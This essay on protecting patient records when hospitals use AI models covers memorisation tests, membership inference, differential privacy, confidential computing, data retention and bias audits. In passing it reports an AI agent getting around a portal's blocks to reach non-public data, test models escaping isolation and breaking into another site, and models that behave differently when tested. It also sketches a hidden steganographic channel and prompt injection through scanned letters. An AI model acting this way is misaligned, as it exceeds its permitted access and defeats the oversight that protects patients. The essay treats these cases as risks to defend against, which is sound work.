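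Rare records are at risk even when they aren't repeated. If a condition appears once in the collection, everything the model learns about it from those records comes from one patient. That patient is also easier to recognise than someone with high blood pressure, so a leak about her does more harm.

### When a model only reads a record

A model that only reads a record to answer a request holds it in temporary memory and keeps the same weights. But the record can still get out through the software around the model:

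| Route | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Logs | The supplier saves each request, and an employee or thief reads it |
| Later training | The supplier uses saved requests to train its next model |
| Stored memory | The assistant saves a note about the patient and uses it in a later conversation |
| Connected tools | The model puts a diagnosis into an email, a web search or a form |
| Other users' sessions | A software fault shows one user's text to another |

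A model can memorise the records it processes only if it is later trained on them. Even without such training, an ordinary software bug can expose records to other users. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations.

Connected tools are harder to control, because what leaves the system depends partly on the model's output. They can also expose an organisation's data to an agent it didn't deploy. In September 2026 the Australian Prime Minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a portal for Medicare statistics in June, according to Armitage (2026), in *Physicians for AI Safety*. The agent had been assigned to research public medical spending. When the site blocked it, it got around the blocks, retrieved some information that wasn't public and wrote files to the internal server. OpenAI discovered this in August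 and told the Australian agency on 10 September, by email to a public inbox. Officials don't believe the agent reached any personal information.

### Planting records to measure memorisation

Carlini, Liu and colleagues described the standard test for memorisation in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). Before training, the testers insert made-up records that contain random secrets, known as canaries. After training, they check how probable the model finds each secret compared with every other value it could have had. If the true value comes out as the most probable, its rank is 1. The score is

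exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, log₂(1) is zero, so its exposure is about 30 bits, the highest possible. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 20 bits, and an attacker who could try the top 1,000 numbers would still find it.

A number that the model has not memorised is equally likely to have any rank. It has a one in two chance of scoring at least 1 bit, a one in four chance of scoring at least 2, and in general a chance of

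2⁻ᵏ

of scoring at least k. A score of 10 would happen by luck about once in 1,000 numbers, and a score of 20 about once in a million. So even one planted number with an exposure of 20 is strong evidence of memorisation. The test can also detect traces too faint for the model ever to print the secret, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out.

The hospital group could plant some numbers once, some ten times and some 50 times, to learn how many repetitions lead the model to memorise a number. It would have to plant them before training, so a hospital that buys a finished model can't do this. If the supplier's website doesn't show the model's probabilities, that hospital can't calculate ranks either. An invented record may also be easier or harder to memorise than the real ones around it.

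### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference needs no planted records. It tests whether a particular record was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model finds that record suspiciously easy to predict. One simple version compares a model before and after a hospital trains it further on its own notes:

score = log P(record, after training) − log P(record, before training)

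A high score suggests that the hospital trained on this record, or on others very like it. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) improved on this test in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* by looking only at the tokens the model gets wrong. Suppose a note names a rare drug and the model's first guess is a common one. If training has still raised the rare drug's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 50, the model was probably trained on this note. The test needs only two runs per record, and Ilić and colleagues concluded that the privacy risks of fine-tuned language models were "substantially greater than previously understood".

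The attack works best on overfit models, which predict their training records much better than new ones. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that small hospital data sets often produce overfit models.

If everyone in a model's training data was a patient at an HIV clinic, just learning that someone is in the data can harm them. But tests for this produce false alarms, so they are most dangerous to people the attacker already suspects were patients. Suppose a test catches half of the people in the data and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. An insurer runs it on the records of a million customers, of whom 2,000 attended the clinic. It will flag 1,000 of them, along with 9,980 people who never went there, so only about 9% of the flags will be right. If the insurer already had reason to think there was a 50% chance that a particular customer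 had attended, a flag would raise that to 98%.

### What tests of health models have found

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested EHRMamba2, a model that reads a patient's history as a series of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, and predicts the codes that come next. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified American hospital records. The team gave the model part of a patient's history, without any code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and checked how well its predictions picked out the patients who had that diagnosis. These are the AUCs:

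| What the model received | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Someone who knew only a patient's age would have learned almost nothing from the model. Its predictions improved when it was given more codes, but that doesn't prove memorisation, since a doctor who reads more of a history also guesses better. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells, which is a reasonable medical inference. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls. The researchers flagged this case because the prompt contained no clear sign of drinking.

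The researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again to tell memorisation from ordinary inference. A prediction that vanished when the patient became a year older would probably come from one person's record. In the two examples reported, the prediction stayed about the same at similar ages. The histories that the model reproduced most closely consisted mainly of routine tests, usually with normal results. A membership test found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data. However, two prompts based on rare diagnoses produced worrying results, one of which pointed to dependence on sedatives.

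Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a similar kind of model on 228,508 patients from the same collection. They tested it on 300 training patients with depression and 300 patients from outside the training data. Each prompt was the shortest opening of a patient's record that matched no other patient in the training data. The best version of the model produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for the training patients and 16.8% for the others, so the prompts revealed no more about patients in the training data than about those outside it. However, the prompts were very short, and many patients' depression appeared much later in the record.

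The team also trained a second copy with a random label, A or B, at the end of every patient's history. Because the label had only two possible values, no patient's exposure could exceed 1 bit, so they looked for a pattern across the whole group. The AUC for recovering the labels was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for everyone else. The model had retained a little information about many patients' labels, but not enough to reveal any one patient's label reliably. When the team deliberately overfitted a model on 1,000 patients, the AUC was 1.000. This shows that the test can detect strong memorisation, and that a small clinic can't assume its own model is safe because a model trained on many more patients memorised little.

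### Which leaks harm a patient

Free text produced much worse results. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, further trained an open language model on 378,035 notes from American family doctors, with the names left in. All 26,948 patients had at least one sensitive diagnosis, such as HIV, depression or an abortion. The researchers then simulated attackers who knew different amounts about a patient.

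An attacker who knew the patient's age, sex, job and family circumstances did no better than chance at recovering the diagnoses. But an attacker who knew her name, date of birth, doctor, practice and latest appointment could get the model to copy passages from her notes in 95.9% of attempts. The AUC for recovering the diagnoses was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Anyone who has seen an appointment reminder might have most of these details. A violent partner who shares her email account, for example, could use the model to find out about an abortion.

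About 36% of the copied text was unrevealing because it came from templates, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient doesn't have. Counting copied words would therefore exaggerate the harm. It could also miss some harm, because a model can reveal that a patient has HIV by naming the drugs for it, without copying a sentence. Ronaghi and colleagues compared the training patients with similar patients outside the training data to avoid mistaking a good guess for a leak.

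These results don't contradict Stibbe's, because the two studies differed in almost every way that might matter. Ronaghi's model was far larger, and it processed prose that contained names. The two studies alone can't show how much each difference contributed to the different results. Ronaghi's study is more relevant to a hospital that plans to train a language model on identifiable notes.

Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, suggest judging every leak by what the attacker must already know and what the model then reveals. An attacker who needs the first half of a psychiatric note to extract the second half has probably already broken into the records system. If a general request for a brain scan produces a near-copy of a real patient's, anyone could cause the leak, but the image may reveal little until someone links it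 to a name. Their scenarios also include a leak without an attacker, in which a doctor writing one patient's discharge note accepts a suggestion from the model that contains a different patient's name and phone number.

### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

The largest dispute over training on health records concerns Foresight, a model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history. Researchers had tried an earlier version at two London hospital trusts, according to King's College London's *AI to predict healthcare needs*. For the national version, they used Llama 2, an open model from Meta (Ball, 2025, *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*). NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, between November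 2018 and December 2023. The data and the trained model stayed inside NHS England's secure computing environment, where only approved researchers could use them.

The researchers announced the project in May 2025. Within weeks, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told it that data GPs had supplied for Covid-19 research was being used to train an AI model (Digital Health, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure "data isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator. NHS England told Pulse that it would pause the project while its data protection officer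 reviewed it.

In July the campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO that the project had skipped reviews by NHS England's own advisory groups. It also disputed that removing names had made the records anonymous. The dates on which a mother of three gave birth are almost certainly unique to her, and they remain in the data, so anyone who knows her children's birthdays could find her record and read the rest of it.

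The doctors' objection had little to do with opacity. They would have made the same complaint if researchers had used the Covid data to build a readable list of five rules. An attacker would also learn almost nothing from a membership test on Foresight, because nearly everyone in England was in the training data.

Opacity matters more to what happens to the model afterwards. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential argues that such models contain patient data "in a way no one can check". It wants researchers to test them inside the secure environment and release only findings that people can read, such as which patients benefit from a drug. That seems sensible while nobody can list what a model has memorised, and NHS England was already keeping Foresight inside the secure environment. Opacity would also make it hard to undo a mistake over permission to use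 the GP records, since staff might have to discard the model and train another without them.

More than a year later, the project is still paused. Most public information about this period comes from medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is openly hostile to the people who ran the project. According to medConfidential, the ICO found that NHS England was legally responsible for the data and that Health Data Research UK, the research charity that arranged access, was not. In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint. According to the passages medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full data set, but had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment before the pause. medConfidential says the researchers have never submitted the project to the independent advisers.

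The government has meanwhile relaxed the restriction at the centre of the dispute. In November 2025 the health department was planning to open the pandemic data to other research despite doctors' concerns, according to a Digital Health report that MediFormatica's *joint GP IT committee* reposted. medConfidential says a formal direction in 2026 authorised this. Outsiders cannot easily check how the regulator handled the case, because it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

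### How much of the risk comes from opacity

Readable models can also memorise patient records, so opacity isn't the cause of memorisation. A list of rules might include one that applies only to a 97-year-old woman in a particular village and reveals her diagnosis. But staff could find and delete that rule before releasing the model. With a neural network, they have to test for memorisation by trying to extract records. If they fail, someone with a better method may still succeed later. Differential privacy reduces reliance on these tests by mathematically limiting how much any one record can change what the model reveals.

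Even a perfect reading of a model's weights wouldn't always show whether the data it stores exposes someone. It might show that the model had stored three dates of birth next to a diagnosis, but whether anyone could identify a particular mother from them depends on who else knows her children's birthdays.

If a hospital only has a model read its records, the model's opacity adds little to the risk unless the model has tools. The hospital can still lose data in all the usual ways, as in two 2026 cases where the ICO's accounts mention no AI model. In the first, an insurer asked a GP surgery for five years of a terminally ill patient's records, to be sent to the patient first. The surgery sent 23 years of records directly to the insurer, and the ICO reprimanded it in February (ICO's *GP surgery reprimanded after excessive medical history of terminally ill patient sent*, 2026). The surgery had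 no written procedure for such requests. In June the ICO cautioned a former healthcare professional who had deliberately misused medical information and offered to disclose it for money, after the London Clinic reported the case (ICO, 2026).

Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues likewise say that large data breaches are often an easier way to get medical information than attacking a model. A thief who copied the hospital group's logs might get millions of complete records, while getting fragments out of a model trained on those records would take many prompts and some knowledge of each patient. So the group should worry first about who can open the logs and how long the supplier keeps them.

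It can also choose not to train the model on its patients' records, which avoids most of the risk that opacity adds. To improve the style of the summaries, it could train on a few hundred notes about invented patients instead.

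## Protecting data without understanding the model

A model that never trains on patients' records can't memorise them. Similarly, a model that only reads records can't disclose a file it never received, and it can't send a file anywhere without a network connection. This approach relies on securing computers, networks and permissions, which engineers can inspect, rather than on explaining the model.

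Suppose a small program, or gate, handles every request the model makes to open a file. Let y be any text the model might produce. The hospital group wants this to be true:

for every possible y, files opened by gate(y) ⊆ files this user may see

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The statement covers every y, including the outputs of a model that someone has poisoned or tricked, so nobody has to predict what the model will do. The statement can fail only if the gate has a fault, and engineers can inspect the gate. If the model cannot bypass the gate, its opacity does not matter for this one question.

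### Isolation and least access

The strictest arrangement is an isolated installation, in which an organization copies the model's weights onto its own machines and keeps those machines disconnected from the internet. For example, Anthropic can't reach the copies of Claude that the Department of War has installed. A hospital can do this only if the supplier will hand over the weights and the hospital has the hardware and staff to run them.

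Someone has to check that the isolation works. The Record described two failures in July 2026, both involving test environments that the companies had meant to isolate. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a path that staff had left open by mistake. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Using machines with no physical connection to the internet would have prevented both failures.

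The summary itself can also leak data. If it contains a link to an image, a doctor's browser may fetch that image automatically, and the image's web address can contain a diagnosis. The group can prevent this leak by showing summaries as plain text.

Least access means giving the model only what the current task needs. A model that summarises one patient's record needs that record until the summary is finished, but doesn't need to search the archive or send email. Suppose a hospital group runs 10 million sessions a year, and an instruction hidden in a scanned letter takes control of the model in one session in 100,000, or 100 times a year. If each session can open only one record, the attacker can get at most 100 records a year, whereas if sessions can open the whole archive, one success could be enough to take all of it. The model should also have no more access than the person using it,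 so that a receptionist who can't open psychiatric notes can't get them by requesting a summary.

These limits can make the model's summaries incomplete. If a patient's penicillin reaction is recorded only in a dental clinic's file that the model can't open, the summary will leave it out.

### Removing identifiers

The group could remove names from a record before it reaches the model. A program replaces "Margaret Hill" with "Patient 1", the model writes the summary, and the program puts the name back. The supplier's logs then contain no names, provided the program replaced them all.

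Even without a name, the details in a record can identify someone. Suppose a region has 100,000 hospital admissions a year, or about 274 a day, spread evenly over both sexes and 80 birth years. Someone who knows a woman's birth year and the day she was admitted can narrow the search to about two records (274/160). *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies for the view that simple anonymisation doesn't protect people enough.

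*DP-IPI* (2026) tested a way to disguise indirect identifiers, such as a patient's former occupation, in hospital admission notes that already had the names removed. The software finds these identifiers and rewrites only them, choosing the new wording partly at random. The rewritten notes were about as useful for medical prediction as the originals, whereas methods that rewrote the whole text did significantly worse. Changing "retired roofer" to "retired baker" may not affect a forecast of how long a patient will stay, but in a summary for a doctor it could hide the reason to suspect asbestos exposure.

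### What differential privacy promises

Sometimes a developer does need to train on real records. Differential privacy limits how much any one of them can affect the result. Let D be a collection of records and D′ the same collection without one patient's record. M is the training program, which uses random numbers and can therefore produce different models from the same data. S is any set of models it might produce. The program is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

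Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets how different the two probabilities may be. A smaller ε means more privacy. The δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit.

Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient's record was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. Whatever the attacker does with the finished model,

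new odds ≤ e^ε × old odds

If ε is 1, the odds can rise to 2.718/99, a probability of about 2.7%. If ε is 8, they can rise to 2,981/99, a probability of about 97%.

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Highest probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 6 | 403 | 80% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

A hospital told only that a supplier "uses differential privacy" has therefore learned very little. However, these bounds are upper limits on what any possible attack could achieve, and known attacks usually achieve far less.

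Developers get this guarantee by changing how training adjusts the weights. In ordinary training, an unusual record can push the weights a long way. In the private version, the program works out each record's push g separately, shortens any push longer than a fixed length C, and adds random noise to the total for a batch of B records:

average push = (shortened g₁ + … + shortened g_B + noise) / B

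The noise is large enough to make it hard to tell whether any one record was in the batch. It distorts the average far less in a batch of 500,000 records than in a batch of 50, so the method suits large collections better than a small clinic's files.

The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy from the start, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If four sequences concern the same patient, the limit on what the model reveals about her loosens to ε = 8. A ninety-page record of 35,000 words would fill about 45 sequences, which would raise ε to 90 and leave no useful limit. A hospital should ask for a guarantee that covers everything about one patient, including text that doctors have copied from note to note.

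Differential privacy does not protect a record that the model reads at a doctor's request. It also does not stop the model from using patterns it learned from other people's records to infer facts about a patient, such as guessing from a blood count that the patient has HIV.

### What differential privacy costs

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model trained with differential privacy had memorised its training text. The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy sometimes did. But the model answered 11.2% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. The team judged it about as capable as non-private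 models from five years earlier.

Differential privacy can reduce performance just as much on clinical text. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained small models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They scored each model from 0 to 1, combining the share of its codes that were correct with the share of the correct codes it found. Without differential privacy, the score was 0.52. The best private method scored 0.33 at ε = 6 and 0.26 at ε = 2.

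The measured privacy gain was small because the ordinary model didn't leak much either. A test for whether a record had been in the training data had an AUC of 0.57 on that model and about 0.50, no better than chance, on the private ones. A hospital that chose the private model would lose more than a third of the score to stop an attack that barely worked, but it would also limit how well attacks that nobody has thought of yet could succeed.

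*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) reports that privacy protection modestly reduced the performance of a medical chatbot trained on conversations between doctors and patients. The private versions matched the wording of doctors' replies nearly as closely as the ordinary version did, but similar wording doesn't show that a medical answer is correct. On 500 biomedical questions, ordinary training raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, while the private versions stayed between 53% and 55%. They answered "yes" to nearly every question, as the model had before training, so they had learned almost nothing useful for this test.

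Private training can also make a model's output less accurate. Ramesh and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and used it to generate articles on the same topics. For articles about recent AI products, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. They found that the noise spreads the model's probabilities over more possible next words, including wrong ones, and that a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. That would matter less for summaries, where the facts are in the record given to the model, but private training could still make summaries less accurate.

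The most favourable recent result is about preventing leaks. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in training data between one and 50 times each. After ordinary training, two of four models leaked at least half of the items that appeared ten times. After differentially private training at ε = 5, no model leaked any, even those that appeared 50 times.

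This result is better than the formula guarantees, because ε = 5 applies to a single copy and the formal limit for 50 copies is almost worthless. The result for repeated numbers is therefore an experimental finding, not a guarantee. The 50-copy group had only 80 values, so extracting none of them rules out only extraction rates above about 4%.

Differential privacy makes most sense for a model that was trained on real records and will be shared with people who aren't allowed to see those records. If NHS England ever wanted to release Foresight from its secure environment, a strict privacy guarantee for each patient would be a good condition of release. The hospital group doesn't need that guarantee if it never trains a model on the records.

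### Running a model on someone else's computer

A hospital that can't run its own model has to send records to a supplier. Encryption protects the records in transit and in storage, but the supplier's computer must normally decrypt them to use them, and an administrator could then read them in the computer's memory. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the records in a protected area whose memory stays encrypted to everything outside it, including the machine's own operating system.

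The hospital still needs to know that its records are going into such an area and not to a program pretending to be one. Remote attestation provides the evidence:

1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it puts a secret signing key inside that no software can read out.
2. When the protected area starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in it. Changing even one character of the software gives a different fingerprint.
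3. The hospital's computer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint, the random number and a public encryption key whose matching private key exists only inside the protected area.
5. The hospital's computer checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it approved.
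6. If everything matches, it encrypts the record with the public key and sends it. The software in the protected area decrypts it, runs the model and returns an encrypted summary.

Large models usually run across several chips, including the specialised processors that do most of the arithmetic, and every chip that handles a record needs this protection.

A valid report shows which software is in use and that it is running inside a genuine protected area on a real chip. It doesn't usually show which country the chip is in, so an agency with rules about location would have to establish that some other way. If the fingerprint includes the model's weights, the hospital also knows that it is getting the version it tested, so a supplier couldn't quietly switch to a cheaper model.

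But the report does not show whether that version is trustworthy. A poisoned model will pass every time if the hospital approved its fingerprint. So will software that writes each record to an unprotected log, unless someone read the code and refused to approve it. The summary may still omit an allergy. The protection also depends on the hardware, which can have flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports one in Caliptra that could let a chip's root of trust, the part that verifies its software, run unverified code.

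### Promises not to keep data

Most organisations rely on a simpler protection, a contract in which the supplier agrees to delete their data or never store it. A lawsuit tested such promises in 2025. The New York Times and other newspapers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted it to preserve users' conversations as possible evidence. OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, but by the end of May a magistrate judge had ordered it to keep all conversations indefinitely. A district judge upheld the order on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

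The effect depended on what kind of customer someone was, as OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out:

| Customer | Did the order apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes | OpenAI stored the conversations |
| Programmers' interface, ordinary terms | Yes | OpenAI stored requests for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | Outside the order; the judge confirmed this for Enterprise |
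| Programmers' interface, zero retention | No | OpenAI stored nothing |

A doctor who had pasted a patient's notes into a personal account and then deleted the chat could not have made OpenAI erase the notes. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it was still holding some data from April to September. It said only a small legal and security team could open that data.

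Enterprise customers were exempt because of the scope of the order, which another judge might have drawn more widely. For zero-retention customers, there was nothing to preserve. In November 2025 the court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, and OpenAI asked it to reconsider (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). That sample also excluded business customers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025)).

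A hospital should therefore ask for zero retention rather than quick deletion. It would still have to trust the supplier, and a future court could conceivably order the supplier to store data it now discards. Attestation would help with both problems, because software changed to keep logs would have a different fingerprint, so the hospital's computer would stop sending it records.

Zero retention makes it harder to investigate mistakes. If a patient complains that a summary revealed her HIV status to the wrong clinic, the supplier will have no copy of what the model received or wrote. The hospital needs its own log, which it must protect as carefully as its patient records.

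### The supplier's ordinary security

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, reported that it had got into Anthropic's business systems. Anthropic pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its systems. Cathedral's staff tried for several days to break in and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages.

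Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report, Cathedral did not get customers' messages, the model's replies, source code or weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

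None of this depended on whether anyone could understand Claude. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings, called them serious, and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company's security "is capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with".

The intrusion is also some evidence that separating systems works, since the agents got into the sales records but not the conversations. But staff can still send data outside the protected area. If a hospital's IT officer emails the supplier about a faulty summary and attaches the patient's file, the file ends up in an ordinary business system that the zero-retention agreement doesn't cover. The group should give staff a way to report problems using made-up records instead of real ones, and ask the supplier which other companies'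 software handles its customers' messages.

The intrusion does not mean that Anthropic is unusually careless. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He called this typical of what AI now finds across the industry. Many hospitals have older software and fewer people to fix it.

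### Proving that the surrounding software works

Access limits are only as good as the software that enforces them, and tests can miss rare faults in that software just as they can in a model. Formal verification can do better because a proof covers every input it describes, not just a sample. It used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by a team from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, describes using Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

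РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. The libraries already had test programs that fed them huge numbers of inputs to try to crash them. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements, for instance that no input within stated limits can make a program fail in a certain way. It then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library. If it found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the fixed version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary tests had little chance of finding it.

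Claude, which is itself opaque, wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Nobody will read them all, but a separate program called Rocq checked that each proof established its statement, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. People still have to check that the statements are the ones they care about. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that verified software may still surprise its designers once people use it.

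The proofs also apply only to simple programs that do one thing at a time, on one family of processors and in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A hospital's servers handle many requests at once, usually on other processors. Still, a gate that compares a file's number with a short list of permitted numbers is a small program, and verifying it now looks practical.

Nobody can do the same for the language model behind the gate, partly because "the summary omits nothing that matters" has no mathematical definition and so cannot be proved.

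### What the authorised reader receives

All these measures must let the model's output through in plain words, because a doctor needs a summary she can read. They protect the record along the way, but they don't control what the summary contains.

Output meant to be sent outside the organization can contain hidden data. Suppose the group also uses the model to write letters to insurers. A model with a hidden function could choose between two equally good phrasings at 30 places in a letter. That gives 2³⁰ combinations, just over a billion, which is enough to encode a nine-digit patient number that only an accomplice would know how to read. Having people check the letters wouldn't help, because every sentence would look normal. Few criminals would go to this trouble for a hospital record, but a foreign intelligence service might for a government file.

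The model is much more likely to simply include private details that the reader doesn't need. The gate can confirm that a physiotherapist may see a patient's file, but not which parts of the file belong in a summary for him. The group could give the model only part of the record when it works for physiotherapists, but this could leave out something that matters to the treatment.

Keeping data confidential also doesn't make a model accurate or fair. The algorithm that wrongly treated low spending on Black patients as a sign of good health would have been just as unfair on an isolated machine, in a protected area, behind a verified gate and with no logs.

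## Audits, safety cases and official rules

American health systems were already using the algorithm that treated low spending as a sign of good health when outside researchers discovered its bias. The researchers compared its scores with patients' medical records, without tracing how it combined its inputs. Hospitals and agencies can ask for a similar audit of an opaque model. Most official rules accept this kind of evidence, but a few require something closer to an understanding of how the model works.

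### How an audit exposed racial bias

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. According to industry estimates in *Augmentation or erosion?*, tools of this type cover about 200 million Americans a year. The study included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, which automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%.

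The researchers compared patients who had the same score. If scores measured the need for care equally well in both groups, this would hold at every score s:

average illness of Black patients with score s = average illness of white patients with score s

At the score that qualified patients for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm's developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, without using race as an input. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, largely because Black patients had less access to care.

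A standard accuracy test would have missed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. The developer had chosen the wrong thing to predict, and the problem appeared only when someone compared the scores with how ill patients were.

To do that, the team needed the scores, the medical records and each patient's race, but did not have to interpret any weights. It also needed to know what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, because that explained the gap and suggested how to close it.

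Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that closing the gap completely would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. To get that figure, they simulated replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Changing what the model predicted had a smaller effect. In versions the team trained itself, Black patients made up about 14% of the top group when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted the number of chronic illnesses.

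The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the hospital findings came from one algorithm at one centre. The method also depends on what a hospital records. If its files don't show which patients need an interpreter, auditors can't check whether the scores are unfair to those patients.

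### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list what each kind of access allows. Applied to the hospital group's summaries, the list looks like this:

| What auditors can use | What they can do | What they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | Run test records and attacks | How often a summary omits a planted allergy |
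| Outputs and word probabilities | Guide attacks, test for memorised text | Whether the model finds a planted patient number suspiciously probable |
| Weights and activations | Run stronger attacks, use interpretability tools, retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities | Whether features linked to concealment are active |
| Company records | Examine training data, methods and internal test results | Whether the supplier trained on customers' records |

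Auditors need access to records even when they have a model's weights. An auditor with every weight of the cost algorithm might still not have known that it was trained to predict spending.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query the trained model, because its outputs are direct evidence about that system, whereas a company's documents might describe one it never deployed. But the paper is wrong to treat such results as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since some models can recognise tests and behave differently during them. The company might also change the model after the audit, although a signed fingerprint of the software would reveal that.

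Casper and colleagues think that testing a model's outputs is an unreliable way to find backdoors. They add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Their view is supported by an Anthropic exercise in which the team that could only prompt the model failed to find its hidden objective.

Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak secrets. One solution is to let auditors run any analysis they like on the company's own machines without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues also criticise Google for telling EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code. Google had a point, because source code reveals little about a neural network's behaviour, but the argument doesn't extend to weights or training data.

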